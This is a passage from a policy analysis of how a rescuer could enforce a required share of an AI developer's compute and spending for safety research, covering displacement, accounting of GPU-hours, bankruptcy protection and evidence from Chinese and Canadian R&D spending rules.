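The main weakness of every ring-fence is that money is interchangeable. Suppose a company already spends $300 million a year on safety research when the rescuer requires it to spend $500 million. The company moves its existing projects into the new account, so only $200 million of the required spending is new. The ledger is accurate and every dollar has gone to safety research, but crediting the rescue with the full $500 million overstates its effect by a factor of 2.5.

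This is displacement, in which required money replaces safety spending that would have happened anyway. Displacement is worse if the rescuer supplies the $500 million, because the company can then move its own $300 million to capabilities research. In effect, 60 percent of the rescuer's money would then pay for that research.

The amount of new research depends on what the company would have done without the requirement, and its past spending is only a rough guide to that:

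| Safety spending without the requirement | New spending if the total must be $500 million | Total if the $500 million must be extra |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million, as before | $200 million | $800 million |
| $450 million, because the company was expanding the work | $50 million | $950 million |
| $100 million, because the company was cutting costs | $400 million | $600 million |

The last row may be the most realistic for a failing company. Preventing a cut has some value, even if the total barely exceeds last year's.

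### Two rules from public finance

Governments have dealt with displacement for decades, because they often give money to lower levels of government that already spend on the same thing. In the United States, for example, a large federal programme called Title I funds schools with many poor children. *Disadvantaged Students* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains two Title I rules meant to limit how far federal money replaces state and local money.

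The "maintenance of effort" rule requires a grant recipient to keep up its own spending. Under section 7901 of Title 20 of the U.S. Code, a school district can receive its full grant if state and local spending in the preceding year, in total or per student, was at least 90 percent of what it was the year before that. A district that falls below that level, and has also done so at least once in the previous five years, loses funding in exact proportion to the shortfall.

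In the example, a 90 percent rule would require the company to spend at least $270 million of its own on top of the required $500 million, for a total of $770 million. But because the rule compares each year with the one before, the company could cut its own spending by a tenth every year. After three years, that spending could fall from $300 million to $219 million without breaking the rule. The rule should instead start from a fixed baseline and raise it as the company grows.

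The rule has to cover safety research alone, because a developer could meet a rule covering all research while eliminating its safety spending. Gordon (2003) points out in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* that Title I provided about 2 percent of the average district's spending in 1992, and close to 10 percent even in the 1 percent of districts that relied on it most. A district could therefore use every new federal dollar to replace its own spending and still keep its total above the 90 percent line. Similarly, if an AI developer spent $4 billion on research, including $300 million on safety, a 90 percent rule covering all research would permit a $400 million cut, which is more than its entire safety budget.

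The statute also lets the government waive the requirement after "a precipitous decline in the financial resources" of the district. Almost any company that needs a rescue could argue that it qualifies. When it signs the agreement, the rescuer should set how far the baseline falls if the company shrinks, and then refuse further waivers.

The other rule, "supplement, not supplant," is in section 6321 of the U.S. Code. Districts may use federal money only to add to the funds that their students would otherwise have received. Since nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, a district must show that its method of dividing state and local money gives each school everything it would get if it weren't receiving Title I funds. It doesn't have to prove that any individual cost is additional.

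Someone trying to save the idea of a protected account could borrow this test by requiring the company to allocate its ordinary budget as if the account didn't exist. For example, if other research teams get chips in proportion to their staff, the safety team must too, with the protected compute added on top. This would work at a company with a written formula. But where executives negotiate each quarter's allocation, there is no method to test, and they can always say the safety team would have got less this year anyway.

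For a contract with one company, a high total is easier to enforce than either rule. A rescuer that wants $500 million of new research from the company in the example can require $800 million in all. The auditor then only has to check what the company spent, without estimating what it would have spent otherwise. The parties still need an agreed baseline to work out the $800 million, and a company that expects a rescue might cut its safety spending beforehand to lower the baseline. Title I guards against a similar problem by not letting a district's failure in one year lower the standard for later years. A rescuer could base the baseline on the company's highest quarter of safety spending in the last eight. EconoTimes reported that safety work used 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute, but that figure covers only one week, which is too short for a baseline.

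The company might also try to count other people's money. GAO's *Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2016) found that 16 of 51 states (including the District of Columbia) counted spending by charities and other third parties towards their required effort on a federal welfare programme. One state counted the value of food that a food bank gave to needy families. The programme's rules allow this, but it lets a state count more spending without contributing more itself. An AI developer could similarly count university research that uses its models but that a foundation pays for, so the contract should count only what the company itself pays for.

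### How much of the money sticks

Evidence on whether such rules work comes from school budgets. Gordon studied the effect of Title I grants, whose formula relied on child poverty counts from a census taken every ten years. When new counts came into use between 1992 and 1993, many districts' grants jumped, although poverty had changed only gradually. School spending at first rose dollar for dollar with the grants, but within three years local governments had offset so much of the increase that poor districts were spending little or nothing extra.

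Other studies found less displacement. *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) found that when Title I began in the South in the 1960s, each grant dollar raised school spending by about 50 cents in the average district, and by more in districts that were less able to offset the grant by cutting local taxes.

In *Supplanting or Supplementing?*, Lee (2026) studied the years 2008 to 2017, after many states had tightened control over school budgets. He compared districts on either side of the 15 percent child poverty rate above which they qualify for an additional grant. Districts that qualified showed no sign of cutting their operating budgets, but their capital spending, mostly on construction, was lower by about 6 to 7 percent of the average. Lee's explanation is that districts adjusted their spending where oversight was weaker. The data fit that explanation but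 can't show that any particular grant dollar replaced a construction dollar.

The percentages from school districts don't carry over to AI companies, which have no voters or tax rates, but the pattern is still a useful warning. Displacement at a company might take less than three years, because a single management can move money between teams faster than a local government can change its taxes. It might also appear outside the protected budget. A company that has to give its safety team more chips could stop hiring research engineers for the team, or cut the shared staff who prepare the team's data and keep its clusters running. The verifier should set baselines for both staff and compute, and compare each with its baseline for several years.

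### Reserved cash in a bankruptcy

The rescued company may still fail. In an American bankruptcy, its property goes into an estate that exists mainly to pay creditors. That normally includes any bank account in the company's name, even one labeled "safety research". A rescuer that relied on a promise to reserve the money has only a claim for breach of contract, which generally ranks behind the claims of lenders with collateral. If unsecured creditors recover 10 cents on the dollar, a claim for a missing $125 million recovers $12.5 million. Under Chapter 11, the company can also ask the court for permission to abandon the contract.

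In a trust, the trustee legally owns the money but must use it for somebody else's benefit, so the company's creditors generally can't take it. To get this protection, the company has to give up control of the money. If it can take the money back whenever it likes, a court may decide that the money still belongs to the company. The trust should name a beneficiary, such as a research charity, because courts often won't enforce a private trust that has only an abstract purpose. The trustee must also keep the money apart from the company's own cash, or the beneficiary may struggle to prove which dollars belong to the trust.

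American courts can reverse some payments that a company made before its bankruptcy, including transfers for which an insolvent company received nothing of similar value. Creditors could therefore challenge a developer's transfer to a trust if it was made shortly before bankruptcy. A rescuer can reduce this risk by sending part of the rescue money directly to the trust, so that it never belongs to the company.

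Money in a trust can't pay the company's other bills, so a rescuer that wants a full year's safety budget in trust must add $500 million to the rescue. Holding two quarters' worth, or $250 million, would cost less and still give researchers time to finish experiments and publish the results.

Reserved machines are harder to protect than reserved money. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider can stop service when the bills go unpaid. If it owns them, lenders may hold them as collateral. A trustee could prepay for cloud capacity in its own name, but the researchers would also need the company's models. The contract has to specify who would keep access to the models if the company closes, and under what security measures.

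### Unspent money and unused hours

Money that a safety team doesn't spend in March is still available in April, but unused GPU-hours can't be saved. If unused compute carries over, the company therefore owes the team other hours later.

If the contract allows no carry-over, it encourages the team to rush to use its remaining compute at the end of each period. Suppose the team must use 10 million H100-equivalent GPU-hours in a quarter and has 3 million left with two weeks to go. It would need about 8,900 H100-equivalents running day and night, almost twice the quarter's average of 4,600. The team could easily use up the hours by repeating old training runs with small variations or running an experiment on a larger model than the experiment needs, which would look like full compliance but teach the researchers very little.

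Unlimited carry-over has the opposite fault, because a growing company gains by waiting, as it could under OpenAI's pledge. The contract can remove this advantage by scaling the shortfall with the company's total compute. If total compute doubles every six months, a shortfall of 1 million hours in one quarter would become 1.41 million in the next.

A reasonable limit would let the company carry over up to 10 percent of a quarter's requirement for one quarter, and bank up to 10 percent when it exceeds the requirement. Unspent money above the limit should go to an outside research fund. The company then gains nothing by delaying projects, and the safety head has less reason to approve a bad project in the last week of the quarter, because the money will pay for safety research either way.

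### Paying for a shortfall

If an auditor finds a shortfall above the carry-over limit, the company should owe a payment defined in advance in the contract. Similar payments exist elsewhere, such as the rebates that US health insurers pay to customers and the transfers to approved funds under India's 2 percent rule. For a safety share, the natural recipient is an independent fund that pays for safety research elsewhere. The company shouldn't choose the fund's grants, because it could direct them to its own suppliers and partners.

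At the late-November rate of $2.95, a shortfall of 10 million H100-equivalent GPU-hours would cost $29.5 million. But there is no single market price for an hour on an H100, and the measure makes a large difference:

| Price measure, 2026 | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals, 16 October | $2.74 | $27.4 million |
| Implied rental price, 28 November | $2.95 | $29.5 million |
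| Rental price on the Ornn platform, 7 September | $3.28 | $32.8 million |
| Median advertised price, 12–18 October (provisional) | $3.53 | $35.3 million |
| Amazon's prepaid blocks, October | $5.97 | $59.7 million |

The prices for completed and advertised rentals come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which warns that they rely on different data and aren't directly comparable. The Ornn price comes from a Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). That price was $2.69 a month earlier, so the same shortfall would have cost $5.9 million less in early August. The contract should name one measure and use its average over the quarter. The measure could be a published index, such as the one described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines prices from many cloud companies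 every hour and rejects implausible jumps.

Cash doesn't always buy compute. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a run on rental chips. A fund that received $29.5 million that March might have waited months to use it. Futures contracts would let a fund fix its price in advance, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the exchange operator CME would not have regulatory approval in time for its planned October launch. The rescuer could therefore first ask the company to provide the missing hours by giving outside researchers access to its own machines, and accept cash only if that proves impractical.

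The market rate is also too low to deter a large developer. Ten million chip-hours is about eight and a half hours of Anthropic's total computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, and $29.5 million is less than 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. When customers want more compute than a developer has, an hour on the developer's own chips can earn more than the rental price, so the developer would gain by missing the target and paying. Charging one and a half times the market rate would raise the bill to $44.3 million, and the multiple could rise with each further shortfall.

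A rescued company may be unable to pay even that. The parties can avoid this problem by placing a deposit with the trustee when they sign. The trustee would cover any shortfall from the deposit and return whatever was left to the company at the end of the contract.

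## Measuring how compute and money were used

To charge a company for missing GPU-hours, a rescuer needs a count of the hours that went to safety research. Cloud bills and purchase records show how many chips the company had but not what they were used for, so the count has to come from the company's own records of its computing jobs. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that shared accounting principles let outsiders compare companies' finances. It argues that compute use is hard to audit because no such standard exists for compute, so a rescue contract needs its own rules for measuring it.

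### Logging the jobs

Under VCAD, the company starts with a database that accounts for all the compute it uses. Each entry gives a job's GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. Larsen and Dean would add other details according to the type of work:

| Type of work | Who ran it | What it used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
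| External inference | The customer's account | Model, amount of text, transcript | Whether the traffic feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The internal account | Model, amount of text, transcript | Whether the output feeds into training, and any R&D jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Model, amount of text, transcript | The jobs it monitors |

One sample entry is for an R&D job belonging to a user called "mchen" that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The entry lists the training script and the dataset, so a reviewer could find the code and check whether the job was what the company said it was.

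GPU-hours measure how long a job held its chips, not how much of their capacity it used. A badly written experiment that runs at 25% of the normal speed uses four times the hours. Counting held time is still sensible, because nobody else can use the chips while a job holds them, but it gives inefficient safety jobs more credit. The company should report the average utilisation of its safety jobs next to that of its other research. If a job runs past the end of a reporting quarter, the company should split the job's hours at midnight on the last day, so that it can't choose which quarter gets the credit.

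### Converting chips to a common unit

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into H100-equivalent GPU-hours. It multiplies each job's GPU-hours by a conversion ratio, which is the amount of work the chip does per hour relative to an H100. A chip's ratio varies with the type of job, because training a large model depends heavily on arithmetic speed, while running one also depends on how fast the chip can read from its memory and exchange data with other chips.

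The table applies two sets of ratios to an imaginary firm with five jobs and some idle machines. One set compares the chips by arithmetic speed and the other by memory speed. The ratios are illustrative, and the hours are in thousands.

| Job | Chip | GPU-hours | Arithmetic ratio | H100-equivalent hours | Memory ratio | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | B200 | 400 | 2.3 | 920 | 2.4 | 960 |
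| Generating training data | H200 | 150 | 1.0 | 150 | 1.4 | 210 |
| Serving customers | H100 | 250 | 1.0 | 250 | 1.0 | 250 |
| Interpretability experiments | A100 | 150 | 0.3 | 45 | 0.6 | 90 |
| Tests for deception | H100 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Idle | B200 | 80 | 2.3 | 184 | 2.4 | 192 |
| **All compute** | | **1,080** | | **1,599** | | **1,752** |
| **Safety research** | | **200** | | **95** | | **140** |
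| **Safety share** | | **18.5%** | | **5.9%** | | **8.0%** |

The firm's safety research consists of the interpretability experiments and the tests for deception. Before conversion, they make up 18.5 percent of its GPU-hours, but most of those hours are on A100s, an older and much slower chip. Converting the hours by arithmetic speed cuts the share to 5.9 percent. Using the memory ratios instead gives 8.0 percent, mainly because they count each A100-hour for twice as much. If the contract required 7 percent, the firm would comply under the memory ratios but fall short by about 17,000 hours under the arithmetic ratios.

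Using rental prices gives a third figure for the firm's share. At the late-November prices, an hour on a B200 cost about 3.2 times as much as an hour on an H100. Using 3.2 as the B200's ratio and keeping the other arithmetic ratios lowers the share to 4.7 percent.

These differences can also grow over time. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li used it in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to estimate that the capacity of AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while their arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If a company's capacity grew at the same rates but its safety team kept the same machines, the team's share would fall in a year from 10 percent to 3.8 percent by the arithmetic measure, or to 2.2 percent by the index.

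The contract should list a ratio for every chip the company owns or rents, and a formula for new chips, so that the company can't wait until the end of the quarter and pick the most favourable set. A chip's ratio should be the same whoever is using it. Arithmetic speed is a reasonable default basis for the ratios because manufacturers publish it and much research compute goes to training experiments. It undervalues some chips for inference, so the company should also report the share using ratios based on memory. If only one of the two results meets the requirement, the one based on the contract's ratios counts, but the rescuer learns that the result is close.

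### Classifying the jobs

The company then has to sort its jobs into safety research, capabilities research and everything else, using the contract's definition. Larsen and Dean expect both AI and people to do this. People couldn't classify all the jobs at a large developer by themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026.

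Anthropic has used AI to measure how much of its research AI performs. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation. A company could classify safety research in a similar way, using one model to gather evidence about a job and another to decide whether the job meets the definition of safety research.

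Small classification errors can badly distort the reported amount of safety research because it is a small part of the total. Suppose a firm has 64 units of capabilities research and 4 units of safety research, as in Dean and Larsen's first sample disclosure. If its classifier wrongly labels 2 percent of the capabilities compute as safety research, it adds 1.28 units to the 4 and overstates safety research by 32 percent, so a classifier that is 98 percent accurate can be useless for this purpose. Wrongly labeling 2 percent of the safety compute as capabilities research would subtract only 0.08 units.

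A practical approach is to have people review the jobs that use the most compute and every large job that the classifier labels as safety research. The classifier can label the rest, and reviewers can check a random sample to estimate its error rate.

### Estimating idle compute and publishing the result

The company can estimate its idle compute by multiplying its number of chips by the hours in the period, converting the result to H100-equivalents, and subtracting the hours in the log. This counts any job missing from the log as idle time, so the company should compare the result with the data centre's power use. Supposedly idle chips that draw full power are probably running unlogged jobs.

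If the safety share is measured against all compute, including idle chips, a company can inflate it by leaving machines out of the inventory, but not by reporting a secret training run as idle time. New racks are the most likely to be left out. A company that received a large shipment in October might not add it to the total until January, so the contract should count chips from the day the company could first run jobs on them.

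Larsen and Dean suggest fortnightly disclosures that would each give the allocation, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, which the company picks at random with chances proportional to their compute. If the 30 draws are independent, a project that uses a tenth of the non-capabilities compute has a 96 percent chance of appearing, and one that uses a hundredth has a 26 percent chance. Readers would see most of the large projects and a changing selection of the small ones.

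Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their figures through a channel with penalties for misreporting, starting with the safety framework that California requires and later moving to one with stronger penalties, such as financial disclosures. A rescuer can write the penalties into its contract. Larsen and Dean also think legal liability would encourage companies to check their figures internally, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure the figures were true.

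### Jobs that are hard to assign

**Shared base models.** Safety and capabilities teams often experiment on the same large model, which another team trained. Dividing the training compute according to who uses the model afterwards can overstate a firm's safety share. Suppose a firm with 100 units of compute uses 40 to train a new model and 4 for safety experiments. If the safety team accounts for a tenth of the model's use in research, the firm could credit it with 4 of the 40 training units. Its safety share would then double from 4 to 8 percent, even though the firm would have trained the model anyway.

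The better rule is to count only the extra compute that a safety project causes. The model's original training run still counts as capabilities research, and the safety team gets credit for its own experiments, including any further training it does on a copy of the model. A model trained solely for safety research, such as one with a deliberately planted flaw for researchers to find, counts in full.

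An internal coding agent can write code, start an experiment, read the results and start another. The agent runs on inference servers while the experiment runs elsewhere, so they appear as separate entries in the log. VCAD's links connect these entries, and the agent's compute should go in the same category as the experiments it runs. This will apply to a good deal of work, since IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

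Many users share an inference server at once, so the company has to divide the server's hours among them. It should do this by the number of tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, weighted by the compute each takes. Writing a token usually takes more compute than reading one, and the company should measure the difference for each model. Suppose a model on the server reads 80 million tokens and writes 10 million for customers, while for the safety team it reads 10 million tokens of old transcripts and writes almost nothing. By an unweighted count, the safety team used 10 percent of the server. If writing a token takes four times as much compute as reading one, the team used 7.7 percent.

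An experiment that gives a disappointing result is still research, so its compute should count. Hours lost to a hardware fault should count as downtime instead. If a job crashes after 60 hours and restarts from the beginning, it uses 160 hours to do 100 hours of work, and the lost 60 are downtime. This removes the reward for running safety jobs carelessly without penalizing anyone for a broken chip, because downtime stays in the base. The same rule should apply to unsaved work lost when the scheduler interrupts a safety job. Otherwise, a company could meet part of its quota by repeatedly interrupting its own safety team's jobs.

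**Rented and partner compute.** The base already includes rented chips, but a partner's work on its own chips is harder to account for. Lifland and colleagues describe how a developer could get around a limit on its research by having another company generate training data with AI, or run practice tasks for a model, and send back the results. A firm that uses 10 of its 100 units of compute for safety research could move 20 units of capabilities research to a partner and give up the chips it had used for that work. Its safety share would rise from 10 to 12.5 percent without any more safety research.

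Lifland and colleagues propose that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. That would heavily restrict a single rescued company, because its rivals could still buy the data. A milder rule would add the supplier's compute to the developer's base, estimating it from the contract price if the supplier won't disclose its compute hours. Lifland and colleagues would count compute that the developer gives to outside researchers for safety work towards the safety minimum. It should count only when the researchers use it, because otherwise the developer could meet the minimum with vouchers that nobody redeems.

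**Customer traffic that becomes training data.** When a model answers a customer's question, nobody may know yet whether the conversation will be used for training. If it is, VCAD treats the compute that produced it as contributing to capabilities, even if the company paraphrases the conversation first. The company therefore has to revise old disclosures when it trains on old conversations. These revisions don't change safety's share of all compute, because that total already included the customer traffic. They lower safety's share of R&D compute by adding the traffic to the R&D total, so a company that first reports 6 percent could later have to lower the figure.

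Safety researchers also study customer conversations, for example to see how people misuse a model. This analysis counts as safety research, but the compute that produced the conversations doesn't, because its purpose was to serve customers.

Some customers have "zero data retention" contracts, which bar the developer from storing what they send or receive. The developer can still log the account, model, chip type, time and number of tokens, so it can include the compute in the base, but it can't show a reviewer what the model was doing. This is a minor problem for a safety share when the user is a real customer, because external inference never counts as safety research.

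Misclassification is a bigger problem when the user is inside the company. Larsen and Dean allow for internal inference without stored transcripts, and a company could classify that work however it liked. The contract should require transcripts, or equally good records, for any internal inference that counts as safety research. Researchers studying weapons risks may have reason to restrict who sees their transcripts, but they can keep them in a secure archive for the auditor.

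### What GPU-hours leave out

Even a perfect log measures only how much compute each activity used. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that some uses of compute improve a model far more than others, and training models to reason often brings larger gains per unit of compute than other work done after the main training run. A company could make room for safety by cutting its least productive capabilities research, and slow down very little. Safety research is probably just as uneven, since a small experiment may teach researchers more than a month on a large cluster. Weighting each hour by its expected value would revive the arguments about classification in a worse form, so the contract should keep hours as its measure and use other conditions to protect quality.

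### Accounting for the money

Measuring a share of spending raises different problems, because accountants have to assign costs that several teams share. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, equal to 55 percent of its $16.286 billion revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). If about 4 percent of that expense went to safety research, raising the internal price of compute for safety projects by 10 percent would add about $36 million to reported safety spending over the six months.

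Staff time is easy to measure for people who do only safety research, but much harder for engineers who help several teams. If 1,000 engineers who each cost $1 million a year record 5 percent of their time as safety work on their timesheets, the company can report $50 million of safety spending. That is the cost of 50 full-time researchers, but it may consist of meetings and code reviews that nobody could identify later. One solution is to count only people who spend at least half their time on qualifying projects, and to count only the time they spend on those projects. The project records should show what they did. Pay in company shares, which is a large part of many AI researchers' income, should count in both the safety total and the base, or in neither.

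Shared overheads include offices, lawyers, recruitment and security. Accountants can reasonably divide them by staff or by compute, but the results can differ. If the overheads cost $200 million and the safety team has 4 percent of the staff but uses 6 percent of the compute, its share is $8 million by staff and $12 million by compute. The simplest rule is to leave general overheads out of safety spending, since the company would pay most of them anyway. They can still count toward the total spending against which the safety share is measured, as long as the parties allow for this when they set the required percentage.

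Depreciation spreads the price of a chip over the years that the company expects to use it. Suppose a firm buys $600 million of chips and gives its safety team a tenth of the chip time. Over four years, the annual charge is $150 million, including $15 million for the safety team. Over six years, it is $100 million, including $10 million for the safety team. If the firm has $850 million of other annual costs, including $35 million for safety, its safety share is 5.0 percent with a four-year life and 4.7 percent with a six-year life, even though the chips and the research are the same. The contract should therefore fix the lifetime for each type of chip.

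A clause based on cash operating costs also needs to mention depreciation explicitly. The company pays for a chip when it buys it, and the later depreciation charges involve no cash. A clause that excluded all non-cash charges would treat the company's own chips as free while counting rented ones in full. The company could then raise its safety share by putting the safety team on rented machines and everyone else on machines it owned.

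The internal price of compute is the easiest figure to adjust. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion in a year, including $600 million on compute, which buys 200 million H100-equivalent GPU-hours at $3 each. Its safety team uses 10 million of those hours and has $20 million in staff and other costs. The finance department then doubles the price it charges research teams:

| | Internal price of $3 | Internal price of $6 |
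|---|---|---|
| Safety GPU-hours | 10 million | 10 million |
| Charge for safety compute | $30 million | $60 million |
| Safety staff and other costs | $20 million | $20 million |
| Safety spending | $50 million | $80 million |
| The firm's total spending | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Safety share | 5.0% | 8.0% |

The safety team runs the same experiments with the same people, but its reported share rises by more than half. The firm's total spending stays at $1 billion because an internal charge only moves money between departments. Even if every team paid $6, the safety share would still be 8 percent, and the firm would record $1.2 billion in compute charges against real costs of $600 million.

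A cap on the internal price prevents the largest abuses, but the accountants should also check that the internal charges add up to what the company paid. If the company charges $6 for every hour, they can halve each charge to make the totals match. Another simple check is to compare safety research's share of compute with its share of spending. In the example, safety research uses 5 percent of the compute at either price, so a jump from 5 to 8 percent of spending without new staff or equipment would need an explanation.

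### Anthropic's figure for one week in July

Anthropic published the first known figure of this kind on 17 September 2026. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the disclosure came days after Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. The disclosure covered AI's part in AI research, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. Anthropic said it was interested in compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

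Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute went to safety research from 13 to 20 July. IT之家 adds that the safety share was about 12 percent when the company counted only R&D done by AI. If that work is a subset of all the R&D, it used at most half of the R&D compute, because otherwise its safety research alone would have exceeded the 6 percent total. If it used a quarter, safety research would have had about 4 percent of the remaining compute. In either case, a larger share of compute went to safety in the R&D done by AI than in the rest.

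The estimate leaves out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as compute for safety classifiers, which counts as safeguard compute. Anthropic therefore calls the figure conservative. The figure is close to the right one for a rescuer, since a strict contract would exclude the same things. But the exclusions could be large. If mixed work took up another 5 percent of R&D compute, a company with looser rules would report 11 percent for the same week.

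Anthropic also cautions that the percentage doesn't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is a fair point about staff and ideas, but a weaker defence of the compute allocation itself, because researchers who can get only a few chips will propose experiments that need only a few.

One week is about 2 percent of a year, and the use of research compute varies over time. A developer's safety team might normally use 6 percent of R&D compute but drop to 3 percent during a big training run. If the run lasts nine of the 13 weeks in a quarter, the team's average is 3.9 percent. Measuring in one of the other four weeks would give 6 percent and overstate the average by half, while measuring during the run would understate it. A company under contract shouldn't be able to choose its week in hindsight. Anthropic published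 its figure two months after the week it measured, though nothing suggests that it picked a flattering one. Once the logging system exists, covering every week takes little more work than covering one.

Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and accepts that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. It also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. The July figure is most useful as a rough starting point. It suggests that requiring 20 percent of R&D compute to go to safety would have more than tripled Anthropic's safety share, even though the company already presents itself as unusually concerned with safety.

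As of early December 2026, no other frontier developer is known to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI's 20 percent overhead is for monitoring, and Epoch AI's outside estimates don't separate safety from other research. If a rival reported devoting 10 percent of its compute to safety, it could still be doing proportionally less safety research than Anthropic, because its figure might also include misuse filters and training on human feedback.

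## How required spending shares have worked in other industries

No AI developer has yet had to devote a minimum share of its compute or spending to safety research, so nobody knows how far one would raise its reported figure by relabelling existing or unrelated work as safety research. But governments have set or negotiated minimum shares for other kinds of spending since the 1980s. Researchers have measured how companies responded to several of these rules, and in one case estimated how much of the reported spending was genuine.

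### China's tax cut for research spending

China's InnoCom programme cuts a company's profit tax to 15 percent if it spends a set share of its sales on research and development (R&D). The standard rate has been 25 percent since 2008. Companies have to apply and pass a special audit. Local science officials used to certify companies alone, but since 2008 the national science and finance ministries and the tax bureau have done so jointly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

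The tax cut is all or nothing, so a company just below the threshold gains a lot by reaching it. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, a taxable profit of 100 million, and R&D equal to 2.5 percent of sales. Raising R&D to the required 3 percent costs 5 million yuan and saves about 10 million in tax. If auditors don't detect it, relabeling 5 million yuan of office costs as R&D saves the same tax with no extra spending.

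| Company's annual sales | Required R&D share of sales | Estimated rise in reported R&D, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50–200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

Chen and colleagues found large clusters of companies with R&D shares at or just above 3, 4 and 6 percent, which economists call bunching. Without a threshold, the number of companies should fall smoothly as the R&D share rises. Each cluster appeared only among companies of the size to which that threshold applied. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low taxes before 2008, showed no bunching until a reform removed that advantage, after which they bunched at 3 percent too. The researchers estimated the rise in reported R&D by fitting a smooth curve to the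 companies far from each threshold and comparing it with the actual numbers near the threshold.

Bunching doesn't prove relabelling, because a company can reach 3 percent by doing more research. The researchers' evidence for relabelling is a sudden drop in companies' other administrative costs at each threshold. Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, next to office salaries, business travel and office equipment, so a company that moves a travel bill into R&D lowers its other administrative costs by the same amount. For large companies, the drop equalled about a quarter of the R&D they had to report. Some of the drop could be innocent, since a company applying for a tax cut may look harder for research costs it had overlooked.

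Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company chooses whether to do more research, relabel other costs as R&D or give up the tax cut. They adjusted the costs of these choices until 30,000 simulated companies reproduced the main patterns in the data for large firms, including the bunching and the drop in administrative costs. In the best-fitting version, companies relabelled an average of 24.2 percent of the R&D they reported. The share ranged from 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile to 42.3 percent at the ninetieth, and was highest among companies with few good research projects to fund.

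Relabelling made up about a quarter of all reported R&D, but a much larger share of the increase. In the model, the median participating company raised its real research by 16.4 percent. A large company with that increase and average relabelling would raise its real research from 1.95 to 2.27 percent of sales but report 3 percent. Relabelling would then account for about 70 percent of the apparent rise, and anyone who looked only at the reported figures would overestimate the new research by a factor of about three. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average.

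The companies could also have raised their ratio by understating their sales, but the researchers found no sign of this. China's value-added tax gives the authorities invoices from a company's customers and suppliers, so a false sales figure is fairly easy to catch. Companies relabelled costs where only their own judgement separated one cost from another. For a safety share, cloud bills and chip deliveries can similarly help verify the total compute or spending, which leaves the classification of safety work as the weak point.

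A bigger reward also increased relabelling in the model. With a 6 percent threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabelled share of reported R&D by almost 10 percentage points. A rescuer that sets a heavy penalty for missing the safety share should likewise expect more relabelling and spend more on checking.

### The Canadian drug makers' pledge

In 1987, Canada's parliament passed a law that protected new brand-name drugs from cheaper copies for seven to ten years. In return, the association of brand-name drug makers promised that its members would raise their research spending in Canada to 10 percent of sales. *Multinational Pharmaceutical Companies Shortchange Canada in Research and Development Investments* (Lee, Mahl and colleagues) describes the promise as legally unenforceable and cites a 1993 letter in which the association pledged to reach 10 percent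 by 1996 and to keep the commitment as long as the law remained in force.

The same law created a regulator, the Patented Medicine Prices Review Board, which collects the figures and publishes the ratio every year. It counts spending that would have qualified for a research tax credit under the rules of December 1987. This includes laboratory research and clinical trials up to Phase III, but not market research, sales promotion or routine testing. The board can order a company to file its figures, but it has no penalty for a low ratio. The Patented Medicine Prices Review Board's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which dates the pledge to 1988, gives these ratios for all companies that report:

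| 1988 | 1990 | 1993 | 1995 | 2000 | 2001 | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1% | 9.3% | 10.6% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% |

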